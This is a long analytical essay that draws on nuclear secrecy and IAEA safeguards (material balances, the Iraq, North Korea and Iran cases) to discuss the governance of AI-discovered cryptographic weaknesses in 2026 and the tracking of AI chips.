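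The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than Breit's committee. It created a category called *restricted data*, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The information stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law applies from the moment it exists, even if the person who discovered it has never seen a classified document. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

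In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication, but while the case was on appeal a newspaper printed a letter with much the same content, and the government dropped the case. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech.

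Hatz summarises three studies that draw different lessons from the early nuclear years. Katja Grace (2015) found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, but probably helped later censorship develop and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord (2022) is more sceptical, arguing that even an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to put off safety work until powerful AI has almost arrived. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue that secrecy can itself damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs.

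Grace and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because they are asking about different lengths of time. For Szilard, delaying Germany by even a year would have mattered a great deal. Ord asks whether the leader in a race can count on enough time to make a new technology safe, and the Soviet case suggests it can't. That case may even overstate how well secrecy would work for AI, since the Soviet Union had the design for four years before it had a bomb, and using a stolen mathematical method wouldn't require plutonium.

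### Cryptography in 2026

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely by means of calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, named after its three inventors, the easy part is multiplying two large prime numbers, and the hard part is recovering them from the product. In elliptic curve cryptography, a computer picks a secret number *k* and adds a fixed point *P* on a curve to itself *k* times, using a special rule for addition. This produces a public point

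*Q* = *kP*

An attacker who knows *P* and *Q* has to find *k*. The best published general method takes about √*n* steps, where *n* is the number of points on the curve. For a widely used curve called P-256, *n* is about 2²⁵⁶, so an attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, so a single new idea could make these systems insecure. People trust them because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

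In July, Anthropic described such an idea in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. A scheme that drops from 128 bits to 64 becomes about 18 billion billion times easier to break. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a candidate US standard. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered no one. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

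Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys in November. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), AI agents guided by human experts found them within weeks. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Experts had long advised against keys this short, so the announcement mostly gave people still using them another reason to replace them.

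Anthropic and OpenAI revealed far less about their next findings, which affect cryptography in current use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive systems, briefed its British counterparts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

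Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. A New York Times report, summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), gives the fullest account of the weakness. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes what the companies told officials.

| | What the companies disclosed | What journalists reported |
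|---|---|---|
| Affected cryptography | Some in current use, but not the new US standards for resisting quantum computers | A version of elliptic curve cryptography; one source said only a weaker version |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | "A serious mathematical attack" that needs no quantum computer; the companies have not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough compute |
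| Discovery | Each company found weaknesses separately | Anthropic found the weakness in October, and OpenAI largely replicated it in November |

The amount of compute an attack needs may explain how it can be serious without being an immediate threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method cut an attack on a curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁸⁰. At a thousand operations per step, the attack would take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, two hundred times as many as it takes to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion words. Few criminals could pay for that, but a government could. Whitehouse told reporters that such attacks would remain "the domain of national security".

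An expensive attack would also explain why the US government seemed to contradict itself on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the NSA calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's own notice was addressed to operators of national security systems and urged them to replace their cryptography faster. The most likely attackers of these systems are other governments, and some of the information they hold has to stay secret for decades.

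The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the discovery was hardly an accident. It belongs with things made for testing or defence that could later do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test these skills to learn what a model can do before its release and to give defenders time. They may not have foreseen how well the models would do, since VandeHei reports that the companies told officials progress was much faster than expected. Szilard was in a similar position in March 1939, when he went looking for extra neutrons and was dismayed to find them.

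### How soon others find the same thing

If the weaknesses "have always existed," as the companies say, then nobody has created a new danger, but anyone with enough skill can find them. British government mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret between 1970 and 1974, including the system now called RSA. American academics who knew nothing of this work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. RSA stayed secret for only about four years, even though few people outside governments studied the subject at the time.

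For the 2026 case, it matters whether OpenAI found its weakness independently or replicated Anthropic's. If OpenAI had no hint and still needed only a month longer than Anthropic, other developers with equally good models will probably find the weakness soon. If OpenAI knew that Anthropic had found something, and roughly where, its success is weaker evidence that a developer without a hint could find it. But it would then show how much a hint helps, which matters because everyone has had one since 2 December.

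Someone can be likely to rediscover a weakness even if each group working alone is unlikely to. If five capable groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding it in a given year, the probability that at least one would find it that year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### How many people know

People who know a secret can also leak it. If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret in a year, a hundred people have about a 90% chance of keeping it for that year. Two thousand people, roughly the staff of Los Alamos, have only about a 14% chance. The Manhattan Project reduced the risk by telling most workers very little, but it could not keep the design from Fuchs, who needed it to do his job.

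Staff at two AI companies and officials in two countries are among those who know something about the 2026 weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal. Most of these people presumably don't know the method. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work from the companies, which are largely responsible for their own security.

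Handing the secret to the NSA would not make it safe either. The agency knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying. Someone obtained the NSA's exploit, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but those computers' owners had not installed it.

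### Whether defenders can repair the weakness

Secrecy is most valuable when defenders can use the time it gains. No engineer can make a city withstand a nuclear bomb, so the physicists who withheld papers could only delay the danger. Cryptographers, by contrast, can replace a broken system, and once everyone has switched, the old attack no longer works on new messages and its discoverers can safely publish it.

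Some of this work is under way. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Google has set a deadline for some website certificates, which are files that prove a site's identity and are signed by an organisation that browsers trust. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that from 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will reject certificates if any organisation above them in the chain uses a P-256 key. About one in four current certificates has such a chain, but nearly all will expire before the deadline, so most site owners won't notice the change.

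The repair may be a clue to the discovery, because organisations that stop using P-256 must switch to RSA or to P-384, a larger elliptic curve. An analyst who read about the change alongside the New York Times report would have a good idea where to start looking, much as Flyorov did when he noticed the missing papers. However, Google may have had other reasons for its choice, and neither AI company has named P-256.

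Replacing cryptography does nothing for messages that an attacker has already copied. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca makes the problem precise. Let *x* be the number of years for which information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the system that protects it, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break that system. Some secrets will come out too early if

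*x* + *y* > *z*

For example, suppose an embassy's messages must stay secret for 15 years, replacing its encryption takes one year, and an attacker needs ten years to break the current encryption. The attacker will then be able to read messages from the year before the switch at least five years too soon. Upgrading the encryption can't protect data that has already been stolen. According to the New York Times, US officials worry that China could eventually decrypt large amounts of data it has stolen over the past 15 years or so.

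Defenders also need a sound replacement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes the unpublished discovery from papers in which Anthropic described theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms. One is ML-KEM, which the NSA still plans to move to. The papers give no reason to abandon it, and the companies say that the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated. But ML-KEM relies on the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), as HAWK did, and it would be rash to assume that nobody will find a worse weakness.

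### The dispute over pausing the research

In the weeks before the announcement, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. None of the three had publicly confirmed this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December, Reuters reported that both companies and Google had paused (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026), but VandeHei, writing the same day, thought it unclear whether all of them had. The NSA told the New York Times that it was collaborating with the companies on defence and research, not "slowing down advances in technology" (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*).

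The NSA is also weighing longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Sam Altman supports letting the government decide who sees what, and calls encryption a "special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

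Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement and add that cryptographers normally come to trust a system when it survives repeated attempts to break it.

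Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long pause. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up most of the lead. Her argument is weaker against a short pause in research on attacks against old systems. Defenders are already replacing those systems, so another attack would tell them little they could act on, while giving spies one more thing to steal. But pausing research on attacks against the new standards would be a mistake, because defenders need to know about any serious weakness before the whole internet depends on those standards.

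The proposed "first look" has its own drawback, because the NSA intercepts other people's messages and can use a weakness it learns about early until someone repairs it. The agency did issue a public warning this time, and VandeHei writes that it did so sooner than even the companies had expected.

Security clearances would bring back something like the born-secret rule. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. But the 1946 act covers only atomic information, and a US official told the New York Times that the NSA did not believe it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

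For now the arrangement depends on cooperation that outsiders can't examine. Johnson describes how the lack of detail fed rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. Some secrecy about the method is easy to defend, but the government could publish an official list of the affected algorithms without explaining the attack. This would help companies decide which systems to replace first. It would also tell rivals more about the discovery, though they can probably infer most of this already from the press and Chrome's timetable.

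## How the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted

Secrecy kept the bomb's design from other countries only briefly, so governments have relied more on tracking the material a bomb needs. The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through measures called *safeguards*, which work much like a financial audit. A state declares what material it has, inspectors compare the declaration with what they can count and weigh, and the IAEA reports any discrepancy it cannot resolve.

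### What states agree to

The IAEA can inspect a country only with that country's agreement. *Case Study*, von Knebel's review of safeguards and their lessons for AI standards, traces the system to 1959, when the IAEA first applied safeguards to uranium trade between Canada and Japan. Early agreements covered only particular reactors or shipments, so a state could own other nuclear material that nobody inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, as their side of a bargain with the nuclear-armed countries.

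The IAEA published the model text for these *comprehensive safeguards agreements* as INFCIRC/153. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have voluntary agreements instead, and the IAEA chooses what to inspect from a list they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on specified items. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities that year, according to the IAEA (2025).

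The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines *diversion* under a comprehensive agreement as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make a nuclear explosive "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors don't have to prove what a state wanted the material for.

The agreements have limits that a state can use whether or not it is cheating. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, so they do not cover ore. After making an arrangement with the IAEA, a state may also remove material from the usual checks while it is used for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine reactor.

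### From the declaration to the Security Council

The state starts by reporting to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where it is. It also sends the design of each plant, with a new plant's design due as soon as the state decides to build. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into accounting areas and to choose the points where inspectors will measure what goes in and out.

Inspectors then visit the plant. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also check that the building matches the drawings, since an extra pipe could carry plutonium around the measuring points. During routine inspections, they can go only to agreed places in the plant.

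Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors close a container with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving signs. The inside of the IAEA's traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of scratches, which inspectors photograph beforehand and later check against the photograph. Cameras record places that material would have to pass through, such as the pool where a reactor's spent fuel cools. If the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

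Inspectors assume the operator may be trying to fool them. A cheating state might falsify its records, replace stolen fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are in the building. Random checks are good at catching dummies. If an operator has replaced 10 of 200 items, inspectors who test 50 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

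Staff at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna put all this together and draw a conclusion about each state every year. If a serious problem remains, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can find the state in *non-compliance*, meaning it has violated its agreement, and report it to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The IAEA itself can do almost nothing to punish a state, and von Knebel calls its powers in such cases "only symbolic".

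### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around how much missing material would matter and how quickly someone could use it. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount from which a bomb could possibly be made. The *conversion time* is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. For a stock of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The table adds the IAEA's traditional goals for other materials, which it relaxes for some states with a good record.

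| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

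A significant quantity is larger than the amount in a finished bomb because it allows for losses in manufacturing. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some critics think the threshold is far too high. In 1995, the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less material and that the figure for plutonium should be about 1 kg.

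The IAEA could also meet its detection goals and still notice a diversion only after the material had been made into bomb parts. A state could convert diverted plutonium metal in ten days, nearly three weeks before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the loss. Conversion times are worst-case estimates, though, which assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised on substitute metals and tested the rest of the bomb. Few states could do all that without attracting attention.

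### The material balance

A power reactor is fairly easy to audit because its fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant is much harder. Workers dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, which moves through the plant as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the pipes and some goes out with the waste. Inspectors have to measure the plutonium in bulk, and every measurement has some error.

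At intervals the operator clears out the equipment and measures everything in the plant. Inspectors can then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and ends the year with 590 kg. The *material unaccounted for* is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. This doesn't mean that anyone took it. Because of measurement errors and losses, the figure is almost never zero in a real plant. It can even be negative, when the plant measures more plutonium than expected from its records.

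Eight tonnes a year is realistic, since Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly that much. If the measurement error for the year is 1% of that, the balance has a standard error of 80 kg, so it will be within 80 kg of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The 10 kg in the example is well inside that range, so inspectors can learn almost nothing from it.

They have to decide how big a gap should count as an alarm. If they are willing to accuse an honest operator falsely one year in twenty, they should set the alarm at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. But they would catch a thief who took exactly 132 kg only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to add to it. To catch the thief 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger. The detection limit is therefore about

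3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

or 33 significant quantities. A thief who took only one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than an honest operator. Better instruments help, but to detect the loss of 8 kg from an annual balance of this size, the plant would have to reduce its error from 1% to about 0.03%, which is far beyond what such plants achieve.

More frequent balances partly solve this problem. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and the detection limit falls to 22 kg, just under three significant quantities. Inspectors would also learn of a large theft within weeks instead of at the end of the year.

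Monthly balances work less well against someone who takes a little at a time. If each month's error were independent of the others, the errors would partly cancel, and the standard error for the whole year would be 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. The limit for the year would then be 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month. If all the error came from such instruments, nothing would cancel and the limit for the year would be back at 264 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the limit would fall between these two figures.

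The IAEA needs seals and cameras because stealing 8 kg of plutonium from a large plant barely affects the material balance. The thief still has to open a container or carry the material through a door, and a seal or camera can register that however small the amount. But a broken seal shows only that somebody opened the container. Inspectors have to measure again to find out whether anything is missing, and they may never know if a camera has failed in the meantime.

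### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq evaded this system without diverting any of the material that inspectors were counting. It had accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972, and inspectors regularly checked the research-reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and found it all present. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had spent years and a lot of money on a secret programme to enrich uranium, chiefly by an electromagnetic method that the United States had used at Oak Ridge. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspectors did not enter.

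Iraq broke its comprehensive agreement by hiding nuclear material, since such agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state declares it. Von Knebel is therefore too lenient in writing that Iraq was "(in theory) 100% compliant" by the standards of 1990. The IAEA was also at fault, because it mostly checked whether declarations were correct and did little to find out whether they were complete.

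Iraq also tried the kind of diversion that safeguards were designed to catch. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors were visiting only about twice a year, so Iraq hoped to finish the extraction between visits. It had not got far when American and allied aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991.

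The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which led to the *Model Additional Protocol* (INFCIRC/540) of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories test the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

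The Additional Protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA can draw its *broader conclusion*, that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities, only for states with both. According to the EU (2026), commenting on the IAEA's report for 2025, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. It could not draw this conclusion for Ukraine because the war has prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, but it found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern.

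Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA looked hard and found no signs of cheating. The IAEA admits in its glossary that it cannot give "absolute assurance". Rost contrasts nuclear inspectors, who can measure, with AI testers, who can never prove that an ability is absent. This contrast is too sharp, because inspectors can't prove that a country has no hidden enrichment plant either. They do have an advantage, because they know that such a plant needs uranium, specialised equipment and a building, and they can look for each of these.

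### North Korea

North Korea is the best example of measurement exposing a false declaration. It joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA checked this by measuring americium in plutonium samples. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one kind of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations over about three years. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, though the IAEA couldn't tell how much.

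In 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council. In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and inspectors monitored the freeze. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods they had been monitoring. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

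Inspectors returned for a time, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the IAEA has had no access since, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). It now monitors the country through published material and satellite images, which can show new buildings but can't be used to weigh the uranium inside. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that a new enrichment building at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, could hold up to 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges), according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). An extension to another enrichment plant there went up in little more than a month, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

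No state is known to have built a bomb from material that IAEA inspectors were monitoring at the time. One reason may be that safeguards deter diversion, which is one of their purposes. Another may be that a government that wants a bomb finds it easier to hide a plant, as Iraq did, or to expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. In either case, inspections make it harder to build a bomb from civilian material, and an expulsion warns other countries that a government may be seeking one.

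### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974, but others had to expose its most sensitive plants. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another, Fordow, in 2009. In 2006 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council because Iran was not helping inspectors investigate activities it had hidden, and the council eventually imposed sanctions. The council suspended them under a 2015 nuclear deal that also brought much closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

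Inspectors also detected traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance.

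Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the 13th, and the United States joined on the 22nd. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

Until then, the IAEA knew a lot about Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Director General Rafael Grossi has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

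Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where all that uranium is. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. By the end of July the IAEA had missed its goal of checking highly enriched uranium within a month. Iran later let inspectors into undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. In February 2026 the IAEA, using satellite images, saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped again. By June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

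On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China opposed the referral and both have a veto, so the council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi appealed to Iran at a council meeting in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

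In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

Iran argues that the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and says it will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready and that there is no technical obstacle. The traffic at Isfahan weakens Iran's claim, at least for that site and before the second round of attacks. Iran has a stronger complaint that it was bombed while under inspection, which the IAEA itself calls unprecedented.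 The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants, but they also left the IAEA without reliable knowledge of the uranium, and Iran's refusal to give inspectors access has kept the agency from regaining it.

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a question that even an accurate inventory of its nuclear material couldn't have settled. Brundage, who supports an AI counterpart to the IAEA, suspects that such a decision is much harder for inspectors to verify than large-scale enrichment.

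### What the method assumes

The IAEA's procedure depends on a material that every nuclear bomb needs and that instruments can identify and weigh. It also depends on the owner knowing what it has, because the IAEA starts from the owner's declaration. The procedure is designed to detect deliberate acts, such as removing plutonium from a plant or building another plant in secret.

The IAEA's methods assume that diversion is deliberate, although the agency does not have to prove a motive. It counts removal for unknown purposes as diversion, and when its analysts work out how a state could get material for a bomb, they make no judgement about whether the state intends to. But the routes they analyse still consist of things a government would have to choose to do, such as removing spent fuel, reprocessing it in secret and turning the plutonium into metal. The IAEA also expects the risk of early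 detection to deter a state that is considering diversion, which can work only if the state knows it would be diverting material.

Accounting for nuclear material can sometimes reveal an accident. At the British reprocessing plant THORP, a broken pipe leaked for months before staff discovered it in April 2005. By then, liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium had collected in a sealed cell. A discrepancy in the plant's accounts helped lead staff to the leak. The accounts were useful because the plutonium had moved, but a criticality accident can happen even when all the material is accounted for.

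A dangerous discovery can also leave the material accounts unchanged. If inspectors had visited Fermi's laboratory in Rome in 1934, they would have found all his uranium in place. He was splitting far too little of it to detect by weighing, and he could not have declared the fission because he did not know it was happening.

An unintended weapon capability in an AI model would escape such an audit for the same reasons. If Anthropic had declared its computers, its training text and the weights of Mythos Preview, inspectors who checked everything would have found nothing missing and no forbidden use of the equipment, because, according to Anthropic, the hacking ability came from the same training that made the model good at programming. Anthropic might have declared in advance that such an ability was possible, but it could not have said how strong the ability would be before testing the model.

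The IAEA classifies nuclear material by what somebody could make from it, regardless of what they intend, so uranium enriched to 20% for a research reactor falls under the same rules as uranium enriched for a bomb. To regulate AI in this way, inspectors would need to measure something beforehand that showed how dangerous a model was likely to be. In *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, Kamel (2024) finds data, algorithms and computing power all harder to pin down than nuclear material. He thinks computing power is the most tangible of the three because it depends on physical chips.

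## Counting AI chips the way inspectors count plutonium

Compute comes from chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Researchers have therefore asked whether inspectors could account for AI chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium.

### Why chips look countable

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips should be easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Nuclear exporters keep a common list of dual-use goods, and each item on it has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. In contrast, only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and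 three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could therefore start tracking every new chip at a handful of factories.

Inspectors can also count chips exactly, unlike the liquids and powders in a reprocessing plant, and each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. If a company has records of 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,990, measurement error can't explain the difference, so either ten chips are missing or the records are wrong.

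Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen stock stays useful, whereas AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Belfield points out that a company at the frontier has to keep buying new chips, which gives governments continuing leverage over anyone who breaks the rules.

Counting chips suits the problem of unintended weapon capabilities mainly because inspectors could do it without knowing what a model will be able to do. A developer knows how many chips it is running and for how long, even when it can't foresee the result. Belfield would prefer rules based on dangerous abilities themselves, but for this reason he accepts compute as a stand-in.

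His case depends on compute continuing to drive progress. He says that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling. He also relied on all the important suppliers being in countries allied with the United States, which is less true now. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its own AI chips by March 2026, according to estimates used in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Its chips are slower than Nvidia's, but a registry without China would not count them.

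### From a training run to a number of chips

Researchers usually write the rule of thumb for training compute as

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six per weight for each token. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights count.

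An inspector can reach the same quantity from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is some 29,000 chips working for 100 days. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures they would draw about 29 megawatts, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes.

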